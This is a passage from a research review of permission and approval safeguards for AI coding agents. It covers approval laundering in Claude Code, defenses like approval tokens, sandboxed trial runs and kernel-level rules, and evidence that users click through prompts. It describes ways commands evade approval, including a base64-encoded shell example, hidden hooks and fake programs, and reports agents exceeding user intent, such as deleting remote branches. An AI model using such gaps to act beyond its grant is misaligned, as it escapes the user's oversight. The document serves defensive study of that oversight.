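A confirmation prompt that showed the command would have been accurate, and the agent ran exactly that text. Wang uses the term "approval laundering" for cases like this, where a harness goes beyond what a person approved and doesn't ask again.

### Admitted calls and permitted effects

Wang's definition separates the permission from the call that later uses it. A grant $G$ records who gave it, the agent and session it was given to, the tool, and a scope, which can be an exact command or a pattern. A later call $c$ has its own agent, session, tool and arguments. The two have to be separate because a person approves a pattern such as `npm run test *` before any particular command exists.

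The grant admits the call, written $D_G(c)$, if the call fits the scope and comes from the same agent and session. What the call does also depends on the state of the machine, $\sigma$, which includes the installed hooks and the programs that command names refer to. $E(c,\sigma)$ is the set of effects the call has in that state, including those of any programs it starts, and $\mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$ is the set of effects the grant permits. Approval laundering occurs if the harness runs $c$ without a new approval and

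$$\neg D_G(c) \quad \text{or} \quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq \mathrm{Perm}_G(c)$$

The left-hand condition describes a call that the grant doesn't admit. For example, the main agent may hand part of its work to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions, and the subagent may use a permission that the developer gave only to the main agent. The right-hand condition describes an admitted call whose effects exceed the permission, like the commit with the hook. If someone deletes the hook, $G$ and $c$ stay the same, but $\sigma$ changes and the commit has only permitted effects.

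### What happened in Claude Code

Wang tested Claude Code on ordinary tasks, with no planted instructions and no user present. The permissions were already in the settings file. Most tests included a marked file or address that the agent could reach only by exceeding those permissions, and Wang counted how often it did.

| What went beyond the grant | Valid runs | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
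| An approved test command read a file that its text did not name | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| A saved permission worked in a later session | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| A subagent used the main agent's permission | 19 | 95% | 75–99% |
| A hook added a file to an approved commit | 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| The agent used a different tool from the approved one | 19 | 0% | 0–17% |
| An approved command name led to a different program | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
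| The command's description left out the affected file | 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

The 45% for the hook reflects how often the agent happened to use the approved wording. A commit went through in nine of the 20 runs, and the hook added the notes in all nine. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower commit, for example of a single named file, and Claude Code refused because the text didn't match the approved command. In the last run the agent didn't try to commit. The exact-match rule therefore blocked the more careful commits and allowed the one that included everything.

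In the different-tool test, the agent had permission to fetch pages from one website with a web tool, and it tried to reach another address through the shell. Claude Code blocked every attempt because permission for one tool does not apply to another.

That protection depends on the tool's name. A shell finds the program for a command such as `cat`, which displays a file, by searching a list of folders. In Wang's setup, the search found a different program called `cat` that also changed a file. The tool and the command text both matched the grant, so Claude Code allowed the command. In one run, the model declined to use its read permission to write to a file, but the false `cat` had already written to it.

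The 10% figure for descriptions comes from an automatic check of whether the description mentioned the file. It doesn't measure how often a person would be misled.

### A token that checks who is calling

Wang also built a defense called Approval Token. The token is a digest computed with a secret key, so only a program that holds the key can produce it. It covers the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. Before each call, a guard program recomputes the digest from the call's actual details and looks for a matching token. If the grant is a pattern, the token holds the pattern instead of the arguments.

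Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through the guard. Reuse by a subagent fell from 95% to zero, and reuse in a later session fell from 100% to zero. The test command still read the extra file in every run. The rate for the commit fell only from 45% to 40%, a difference of one run. In that run, the agent had added a harmless `&& git status` to the approved text, and the guard refused the command because it wasn't an exact match, not because of the hook. The replay left out the test with the false `cat`, where Wang expects the token not to help.

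A few live runs gave similar results. The guard refused the subagent or the later session in all six runs that tested them. In one of the commit runs, it refused five other commands but allowed the approved commit, and the hook added the notes as before.

None of the six blocked sessions finished its task. A usable system would have to allow legitimate handovers while stopping unauthorized ones, but Wang didn't test this. The prototype also keeps its key in a file that the agent's user account can read, so an agent that found the file could make its own tokens.

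### Why stricter matching cannot catch the hook

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, a separate study that uses the same term, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that this failure doesn't come from a poor choice of fields to compare. The same agent could issue the same commit under the same grant in two projects, only one of which has the hook. A checker should allow the commit in the project without the hook and ask again in the project with it. If it receives identical records for both, it has to make the same decision in both, so one decision will be wrong.

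Making the checker random doesn't help. Let $\mu$ be the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, given that record. Then

$$\mu(\text{allow}) + \mu(\text{ask}) \le 1$$

so the two probabilities can't both be 1. A checker that flips a fair coin is right half the time in each project, and any gain in one is a loss in the other. The digest in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has the same limit, because it covers only the request to the tool.

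The proof applies only if the record lacks the information that separates the two projects. A system could add that information, for example by recording the project's hooks and scripts at the time of approval and asking for approval again if they change. Wang points out that this wouldn't have caught any of the measured cases, because each hook or script was in place before the grant. To catch them, the system would need to work out what the existing hook or script would do.

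### How much the measurements show

Wang decided what each grant permitted without asking developers what they thought they had allowed. Under Wang's published rules, a grant covers what its text names or directly produces, and only for the agent and session it was given to, unless the settings extend it.

The session rule is the hardest to defend. Anthropic documents that saved permissions for shell commands carry over to later sessions, so a user who knew this and chose "don't ask again" would expect the permission to work the next day. The test also had no real earlier session, because Wang wrote the saved rule into the settings and, for the token, made up an identifier for the session that supposedly granted it. A real second session would probably behave the same way, since Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session. The result is better described as a documented feature that some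 users may not want.

The subagent result has a similar weakness. The prompt told the main agent to hand the approved script to the subagent, so the user arguably authorized the handover. There is still a reason to give subagents separate permissions, since Anthropic warns that they may be less constrained than the main agent and that they inherit some of its permission modes with no way to override them.

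Wang also built the test environments, including the hook and the false `cat`, and doesn't claim that the rates apply elsewhere. Claude Code loaded a summary of the previous session into every run of the main study, so the runs were not fully independent and the intervals may be too narrow. All the results come from one harness with one model. Wang tried to repeat the study on Codex, but its scriptable mode showed no approval step for individual calls.

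Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what happened afterwards, looking at six broad kinds of effect: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers, and calling tools through the Model Context Protocol. In 40 records, the explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced that number to 17, and reading the project's configuration files reduced it to 13.

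Eleven of the runs used public software projects, and in ten of those the explicit fields left out something the command did. In Vite, a popular tool for web developers, an approved package installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote files. But anyone who approves an installation expects it to write files, and general knowledge of the commands was enough to predict the missing effects in all but two of the ten runs. Those two were calls to a documentation tool, and the project's configuration file showed that the tool contacted a remote server. The same gaps appeared in more than one of Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Qwen Code.

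The mechanism is therefore common in real projects and not specific to Claude Code. Neither study estimates how often an approved command does something its user would object to.

### Does allowing `npm run test` mean accepting whatever the script does?

The command `npm run test` runs whatever the project's package file lists under "test". There is a good case that a developer who allows it has accepted the result, because the command has no other meaning and developers run such scripts themselves every day without rereading them. In Wang's test, the package file named the extra file that the script read. On this view, the 100% in the first row of the table is not a failure.

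Wang replies that the person approved the words `npm run test *` and may never have opened the package file. The rule allows a test program to read its ordinary test files and excludes only the one file that Wang had marked, so the result depends heavily on which file Wang marked.

What an approval covers depends partly on who can change the script that the command runs. If the developer wrote the script and the agent can't edit it, we can reasonably treat its usual effects as approved. But coding agents edit project files constantly, and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project. If an agent can rewrite the tests, a standing permission to run them lets it run any program it writes, which few developers would say they had agreed to.

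Even a script that nobody has changed can have kinds of effects that the user didn't approve. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, an agent runs a project's own script for checking dependencies, the outside packages that the project uses. The script also reads a file of passwords and keys and tries to connect to the internet, which permission to check dependencies doesn't plausibly cover. Similarly, a developer who allows a test command accepts the normal work of testing, but a harness can't tell from the command's text whether the script does anything else.

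### Predicting the effects before approval

Zhang and colleagues propose adding predicted effects to the approval record. Before the person decides whether to approve a command, a program reads the files that determine what the command will start, such as package files, build instructions and hooks. The program lists the kinds of effect it predicts and where it found each one, and the record stores this list with the decision.

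The predictions were fixed in advance for 18 workflows from projects that hadn't been used before, and 17 of the workflows ran. On average, the predictions included 93% of the effects that occurred in a workflow, compared with 77% for predictions from the command alone. The number of effects missing from the records fell from 10 to 3.

The gain came with many extra prompts. The tested policy required another approval in 17 of the 18 cases. In nine of the 17 workflows that ran, it did so even though the workflow did nothing beyond what the simpler record already disclosed.

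Broad categories also hide whether the hook in Wang's example adds the notes. A commit starts a process and changes files either way, so the list of effects would be the same. Zhang and colleagues' policy might still require confirmation because it had found a hook, but the person would have to work out what the hook does. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses a more specific prediction. It translates each tool call into a standard form that includes the target and a short description of the expected change, then checks that against the agent's authority. The check can still fail if the prediction is wrong.

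### Running the command first

Another option is to run the command where its changes can be undone, then decide whether to keep them. *ShellVis* (2026) describes `try`, a Linux tool that simulates a command's changes to files, lists them, and offers to apply them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) extends the idea to a whole session through YoloFS, a file system. The agent works without an approval prompt for each command, and the user reviews the accumulated changes at the end.

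Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It first saves the state of a container, an isolated environment on the computer, then runs the command there with the network switched off. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it tried to make. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

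They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, but with a tool that did only what it should. An approver that reads only the text can't distinguish the two versions, which is a practical example of what Zhang and colleagues proved.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
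|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model prevented slightly more harm when given predicted effects than when given observed ones, but it remained uncertain and also blocked most of the harmless commands. With observed effects, it could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. In one task, a compiled program copied a project to a test folder as requested, but also overwrote a source file with a comment. The report of its effects showed the lost line, so the approver didn't need to understand the program.

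Caper also reduced harm on SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks that includes planted instructions and unintentional mistakes by the agent. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% under Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The approver typically took about three seconds per decision, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command.

These results come from a model reading the reports, so they don't show how well people would use the reports. They also cover only one run of each command. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or delay the damage until later, and neither set of tasks included attacks adapted to Caper in these ways.

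### Effects that cannot be rolled back

Restoring a container doesn't undo an email or payment that has already been sent, so Caper blocks the network. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) addresses these outside effects. It defines an effect as one operation by a service provider, such as sending one message, and aims to ensure that each approval leads to at most one such operation.

Suppose a user approves a reimbursement email. The provider sends it, but its confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the recipient may get two emails from one approval. AID-Guard rechecks the exact request when submitting it and keeps the approval reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows a replacement request only after the provider has established that nothing was sent and has blocked the original from going through late.

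In 30 trials on its test system, the payment company Stripe canceled the original payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In a separate simulation where the attacker controlled everything the agent proposed, AID-Guard blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

The strictest version, which required every call to match a list of exact, single-use permissions, made agents much less useful. One model completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks with it and 41 without it. Many failures came from calls to a permitted function with arguments that didn't match the list. In a later comparison, allowing up to three uses and checking the type of each argument let two models complete nine or ten more tasks than exact single-use permissions did, and no attack succeeded.

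AID-Guard protects only the routes to a provider that its operator has listed, and it doesn't look for others. A hook that adds scratch notes to a local commit uses none of those routes, so AID-Guard would not detect it.

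## What should a system do with commands it cannot explain?

Some commands don't contain enough information for a person or a program to predict what they will do. The mediator, the trusted code between the agent and the computer, can refuse such a command, run it without asking, or ask a person to approve it with a warning that the effects are unknown. Weng's analyzer-relative definition allows the last option as long as the prompt marks the command as uninspectable. How useful that mark is depends on how many ordinary commands also carry it.

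### Why commands resist inspection

Encoding is the simplest obstacle. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with ordinary characters, and this harmless command uses it:

```
echo ZGF0ZQ== | base64 -d | sh
```

The first part outputs the text `ZGF0ZQ==`, the second decodes it to `date`, and the third runs the result. The command prints today's date, although the word `date` appears nowhere in it. A longer encoded text could hold any program.

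A command can also contain parts that the shell fills in only at run time. `cp notes.txt "$DEST"` copies a file to whatever location the variable `DEST` holds at that moment, and a command substitution inserts the output of another program. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues found in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* that both features make scripts harder to analyze in advance, so their system analyzes a script while running it. Run-time substitution also causes accidents. In one of the 290 public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell replaces that character with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder.

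Other commands depend on instructions in separate files. `make clean && make` normally removes old build files and rebuilds the project, but the project's Makefile defines what "clean" removes. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the same command deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and its git history in another. A mediator can read a Makefile, but not a compiled program or code that the command has yet to download.

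*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues) attributes the difficulty to the shell's heavy reliance on outside programs and the current state of the machine. Agents add to the difficulty by writing long commands for small jobs. When asked in a test to replace one word in one file, Codex wrote a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for both the old word and the new one. Its longest command in the tests had 330 characters.

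### What Rice's theorem rules out

No analyzer can always tell whether a program will send a file over the network. This follows from Turing's result that no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends this limit to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for every program.

The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's behavior, so if two programs behave identically, either both have the property or neither does. It excludes trivial properties, which are those that every program has or no program has. Let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, and let $C$ be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every $p$, whether $\varphi_p \in C$.

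If we count a program's effects as part of its output, "deletes a file outside the project" and "reads a password" are properties of this kind. No mediator, whether it uses fixed rules or a language model, can judge either correctly for every possible command.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a command's text, however, such as whether it contains the word `curl`. An analyzer can still answer "I don't know" about some programs, or flag everything it can't prove harmless, so that its only mistakes are false alarms. The theorem doesn't apply to a form with fields for a recipient and a subject, because such a form can't express arbitrary programs. A mediator can also record what a program did during a run that has ended, because the theorem limits only prediction.

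Nor does the theorem say how often an analyzer must give up on the commands people actually use. That has to be measured.

### Weng's analyzer, step by step

The analyzer in Weng's prototype handles a command without running it. The prototype is about 500 lines of Python, and the analysis takes 0.056 milliseconds on average. It has six main parts:

1. Normalize. The analyzer removes padding and parts that do nothing, so filler text can't push the important part out of view.
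2. Decode. It unpacks base64, hexadecimal text, command substitutions and variables, and repeats this if it finds another layer inside.
3. Extract facts. It looks for the dangers in Weng's definition, such as a network destination or a read of credentials, and would rather report too many than too few.
4. Read referenced scripts. For `python3 deploy.py`, it opens `deploy.py` and applies the same tests. It clears the script only if the script stays within a limited set of operations.
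5. Track where files came from. It remembers its verdict on files the agent wrote, accepts programs that a local build produced, and treats running a downloaded file as running code from the network.
6. Flag the rest. It marks any command that it can't positively clear as uninspectable.

A command triggers a prompt only if the analyzer detects a danger or marks the command uninspectable. To pass without a prompt, a command must use tools on the trust list, which contains the tools the analyzer accepts as known.

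In the encoded example, the second step recovers `date`. The command can pass if `date` is on the trust list. Otherwise, these rules mark the command as uninspectable even though the analyzer has decoded it completely. "Uninspectable" therefore often means only that the tool isn't on the trust list.

Decoding is useful when the hidden text is hostile. In Weng's demonstration, the agent says the command will apply recommended editor settings, but the encoded command downloads a program and runs it. The prototype's prompt warns of that danger and shows the address and the decoded command.

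Tracking files is less reliable. The analyzer accepts a locally built program because it trusts the build tool, even if the build included code written by strangers.

### Two collections of commands

The analyzer explained 17 of the 22 attacks that Weng wrote and marked the other five as uninspectable. Weng warns against relying on this result because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its own test set but missed common abuses. Two collections that other people wrote provide better evidence.

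GTFOBins is a community catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools, for example to read protected files or gain higher privileges. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands that use 478 tools. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains short examples of normal use, with 28,798 commands from 6,503 tools.

| Analyzer's verdict | Documented abuses | Everyday commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named danger | 405 (30.5%) | 8.9%, by subtraction |
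| Uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 133 (10.0%) | 4.1% |

The analyzer prompted for 95.9% of the everyday commands. It marked 87.0% as uninspectable, 83.4% only because the tool was not on the trust list.

These figures show that the "uninspectable" label is a poor warning, since everyday commands received it more often than abuses did. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands is an abuse, the abuses resemble those in GTFOBins, and the rest resemble the tldr examples. About 1 in 1,460 commands marked uninspectable would then be an abuse, so a person who sees the label would have slightly less reason to worry than before.

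A named danger distinguishes abuses from everyday commands better than the uninspectable label does, if each everyday command was counted in only one category. Weng doesn't report how many everyday commands had a named danger, but subtracting the 87.0% marked uninspectable from the 95.9% that caused a prompt gives 8.9%. Each abuse was counted in only one category, since the three counts add up to exactly 1,330. If the same is true of everyday commands, a named danger was about 3.4 times as common among abuses, and in the example above, about 1 in 290 commands with a named danger would be an abuse. If some everyday commands had both labels, more than 8.9% had a named danger and the warning is less informative.

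Even at 1 in 290, nearly every warning would concern a legitimate command. Such a warning can still be appropriate, because a person may well want to confirm a legitimate deletion. If the warning names the danger, the person at least knows what to check.

Abuses also passed without a prompt more than twice as often as everyday commands, probably because GTFOBins covers well-known tools, which are more likely to be on a trust list, while tldr-pages includes thousands of obscure ones. These obscure tools also affect the 87.0% figure, because each tldr example counts once, however rarely anyone uses the tool. An agent that mostly runs `git` and `ls` could therefore cause far fewer prompts than that figure implies.

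The 133 silent passes vary in seriousness. In 85, the command wrote to a scratch folder such as `/tmp`. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of all the abuses, used extra features of trusted tools, such as a text editor's ability to start other programs.

### Can a static analyzer escape the trade-off?

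All 133 silent passes went through tools on the trust list. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more abuses through. With an empty list, nothing would pass silently, but almost every command would cause a prompt. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

Rice's theorem supports part of this conclusion, since any such mediator must leave some commands undecided if it is never to be wrong. But neither the theorem nor Weng's measurements determine how bad the trade-off has to be. The measurements cover only one version of the trust list, so they don't show how the trade-off varies between versions. Most of the everyday prompts also came from missing information about documented tools, not from undecidability.

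Weng's revisions suggest that better information helps. The prototype let through 15.0% of the abuses at first, and 10.0% after Weng added recognition of writes outside the workspace, better detection of credential reads and inspection of nested shell commands. Weng doesn't report whether prompts for everyday commands increased. If they didn't, the revisions improved the trade-off between catching abuses and interrupting users.

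*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second static checker, which starts from the opposite default. It also normalizes and decodes each command, then scores it on its structure, the kind of tool, the paths it touches and any known dangerous patterns. It allows commands with low scores, denies those with high scores and sends most of the uncertain ones to a language model. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, it wrongly flagged only 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score of 85.64%, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, implies that it missed about a quarter of the harmful commands.

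The two systems can't be ranked because their test sets differ. But CARE's result shows that a static checker doesn't have to prompt the user about nearly every command. CARE is weak against harm that a command's text doesn't reveal. In Wu and colleagues' tests with harmful code hidden inside a project's tools, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under CARE, compared with 71.6% with no approval step.

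A trust list could also become more precise. It now records only that the analyzer accepts a tool. A specification would record what the tool does with each option, so a mediator could let the tool display a file but ask before letting it overwrite one. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) generates such specifications automatically. A language model reads a command's manual and lists the valid options. The system then runs the command with many combinations of options and files, records what it does to the file system, and derives rules from the results. For `rm`, which deletes files, it generates about 8.7 million combinations.

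Caruca's results were correct for 59 of 60 commands with known specifications. In a larger set of 120 commands, it produced partial specifications within an hour for 103. It tries up to four options at a time, which covers 99.998% of the uses in a large collection of scripts. However, it does not account for environment variables, which can also change a command's behavior.

Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca for programs that speed up or check scripts, not for approval prompts. It would suit tools with a fixed purpose, which probably include many of the unlisted tools in Weng's test. It would help much less with `python`, whose effects depend on the program it runs.

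### Replacing shell text with typed tools

A system can avoid much of the problem by not accepting shell text. A typed tool accepts only the named arguments in its closed schema, such as a recipient and a subject, so the agent has nowhere to put a program.

The drawback is that agents do less well. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving agents access to the same work. One benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks at a simulated software company, and the other, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Each cell in the table below gives the average score with Claude Opus 4.8, then with GPT-5.5.

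| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, 45.3% | 41.1%, 39.8% |
| Programs that can only call typed tools | 52.9%, 45.1% | 40.1%, 37.8% |
| A shell | 69.4%, 67.1% | 48.5%, 44.6% |

Agents using a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents using typed tools on TheAgentCompany, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

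The larger gap on TheAgentCompany may be partly due to the typed tools used. TheAgentCompany came with none, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, and a better set might have scored higher. APEX-Agents already had its own tools, and the gap was much smaller there.

Agents with only a shell combined operations through pipes, substitutions, loops or similar features in 94.3% of their calls on TheAgentCompany and 96.5% on APEX-Agents. Most of the features that make a shell productive for an agent also make its commands hard to inspect.

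The middle row of the table is a possible compromise. The agent writes a program with loops and conditions, but the program can act only by calling typed tools. A mediator could check each call as the program makes it, without understanding the program. Mak and colleagues recommend this design where security rules require a fixed list of tools, although it scored little better than direct calls in most cases.

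Typed tools are also only as transparent as the code they run. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a tool whose arguments pass inspection can still start other programs or use resources outside its declared scope. A typed tool called `run_tests` would have the same problem as `npm run test`.

Closed schemas work well for email and payments. But a coding agent's job includes writing and running programs, so typed tools can cover only part of its work.

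### Watching what the program asks for

Even when a command's text is obfuscated, the running program must make system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A mediator at the system-call level can observe these requests without decoding the command.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules there. One rule blocks `git commit` until the project's tests have run successfully, even if the commit happens inside a script the agent wrote earlier. On the paper's benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives tested. It slowed agent workloads by 1.9% and Linux kernel builds by up to 8.4%.

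The rules are hard to state in terms the kernel can use. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for agents. Of the rules that referred to something a system could observe, only 26.4% named every command and path they needed. Most of the others, such as "run the full test suite before committing", required knowledge of the project. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write the detailed rules. A compromised agent could write useless rules, but it can't weaken those that someone loaded before it started.

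In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the person chooses one of three settings for each listed file or folder before a task begins: allow, deny, or allow reading but block network use afterwards. A model may suggest settings, but the person makes the final choice. Under the third setting, a program that reads the file loses its network access, and so does any program it passes data to through a file or a supported connection.

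The person can answer these questions without understanding the command, because they only need to know which files are sensitive. But ContractWarden doesn't protect files that nobody listed, and it assumes that the person chose the right settings. Its tracking is also cautious. If a restricted program was able to write to a file, a program that reads that file can lose network access, even if the file contains nothing secret.

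The system passed all 570 runs of its security tests. In speed tests that mainly read files, it added 12% to 13% to the running time on a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. In the same tests, ActPlane added 33% to 61% on the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical one. These figures are much higher than Zheng and colleagues' own because the tests left out most of the other work in a real agent session.

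System calls also lack context. *AgentKernel* notes that a file write looks the same to the kernel whether the agent had a good reason for it or was following a poisoned entry in its memory. The paper proposes that one part of the system first judge the request and where its inputs came from, then produce a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces while the tool runs.

### Running the command before deciding

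A trial run shows an opaque command's effects most clearly, because the command has already produced them. *NaSh* (2025) is an early design that uses trial runs in a shell that takes instructions in plain language. Each command writes its changes to a separate layer on top of the real files, and the user then keeps or discards the layer.

Wu and colleagues' Caper does this in a container and doesn't rerun a command once it is allowed. The approval therefore applies to the changes themselves, and the command can't behave differently after the preview.

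The record of a run has to be short enough to use. A typical raw list of system calls in Caper's tests was 62.5 kilobytes, and Caper reduced it to a report of 0.9 kilobytes. In one task, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the approving model to block the command. When reports left out the changed lines of text files, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

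Replacing the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode with Caper reduced harm in the hidden-harm tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the same agent and the same approving model.

Even a good report needs a capable reader. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker approving model, the reports reduced its false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reports apparently made this model more likely to approve changes in general, without helping it recognize the dangerous ones.

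It also matters who reads the report. The file system YoloFS shows each command's changes to the agent, which can undo them before the user's final review. In its developers' tests, Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In one of the other three, a script copied the source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of deployment.

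In Wu and colleagues' larger test, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under YoloFS. That result seems to reflect only the agent's decisions, without the final review that YoloFS gives the user. It is still a reason not to let an agent judge its own commands.

Trial runs take little extra computing time. In a test that built the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to save more than 100,000 changed files. A person couldn't review that many files one by one and would need a summary much like Caper's.

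The more serious limit is timing. *Cordon* (2026) notes that checking a command early can prevent harm but reveals little about what the command does, while checking it later reveals more but may be too late for effects that can't be reversed. For example, restoring the files can't undo a program's having read a secret. YoloFS therefore pauses the program when it tries to read such a file and asks whether to allow it, which is much easier to decide than whether to allow an unfamiliar build command.

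Caper blocks network access, which would stop many ordinary software installations. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing approved package sites, since the downloaded files stay in the container and Caper can discard them. Other traffic could go to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a dummy reply. A command that needs the real reply would fail or behave differently than it would outside the sandbox.

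The remaining commands are opaque and must change something outside the machine, such as a compiled program that updates a company's live server. A mediator can refuse them, limit them to one destination, or ask a person to decide while stating that it can't predict the effects. The "uninspectable" label would be more useful here than in Weng's test if specifications, typed tools and trial runs had already handled most ordinary commands, because people would see it rarely enough to have a reason to stop and check.

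## Do people read and understand what they approve?

Kodathala et al. and Irshad et al. tested their confirmation cards on simulated approvers, so the evidence about real people comes from other studies. Hossain et al. ran an experiment with 80 volunteers. Most of the other evidence about real people dates from 2026 and consists of surveys of programmers, usage records from Claude Code and two larger experiments.

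People can approve the wrong action for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent picked out branches on the remote server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

If a prompt had shown the user that delete command, they might have clicked "yes" without reading it. They might have read it without realizing that it would delete the branches on the server. Or they might have understood that and still not known whether these were the branches they wanted to delete. A clearer description would help only the user who reads the command without understanding it.

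### Not reading

People skipped security prompts long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues summarize research on Android's permission screens, including a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, as showing limited attention and comprehension. Other studies found habituation, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning as they see it repeatedly. In bank experiments that AlZomai and colleagues reported in 2008, users missed altered transactions. Hardware wallets have the same weakness. *EthClipper* reports that owners often check only the first or last few characters of a recipient's address, or none at all.

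The remark in *EthClipper* (2021) is an observation, not a measured rate, but it matters because users can't detect a substituted address on a trusted screen unless they compare it with the one they intended.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to large-scale usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's engineering post on auto mode gave 93%. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because perfectly attentive users would also approve 97% of commands if 3 in 100 deserved a refusal.

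Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. This isn't evidence that they neglect the other prompts, because users have more reason to ask for changes to a plan than to a request to run `npm test`.

A better test is to show people a dangerous command and count how many refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

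The drop looks like approval fatigue, since testers are unlikely to forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have included more people who click through prompts quickly.

Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. Some may not have read it, and others may not have recognized the danger. None of the testers' own projects were at risk in the test environment, so the experiment may understate how often programmers would stop such a command on their own machines.

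Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most approval prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't make them behave safely, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate results on prompt injection.

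Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours left to deliver some work, said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

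Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved automatic approval.

Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That can work for a long series of edits, but a user may not be quick enough to stop a deletion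 or a payment.

### Careful code review and careless approval

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Caper, found little sign that people who approve agent actions without close review are careless in general. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action this way. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

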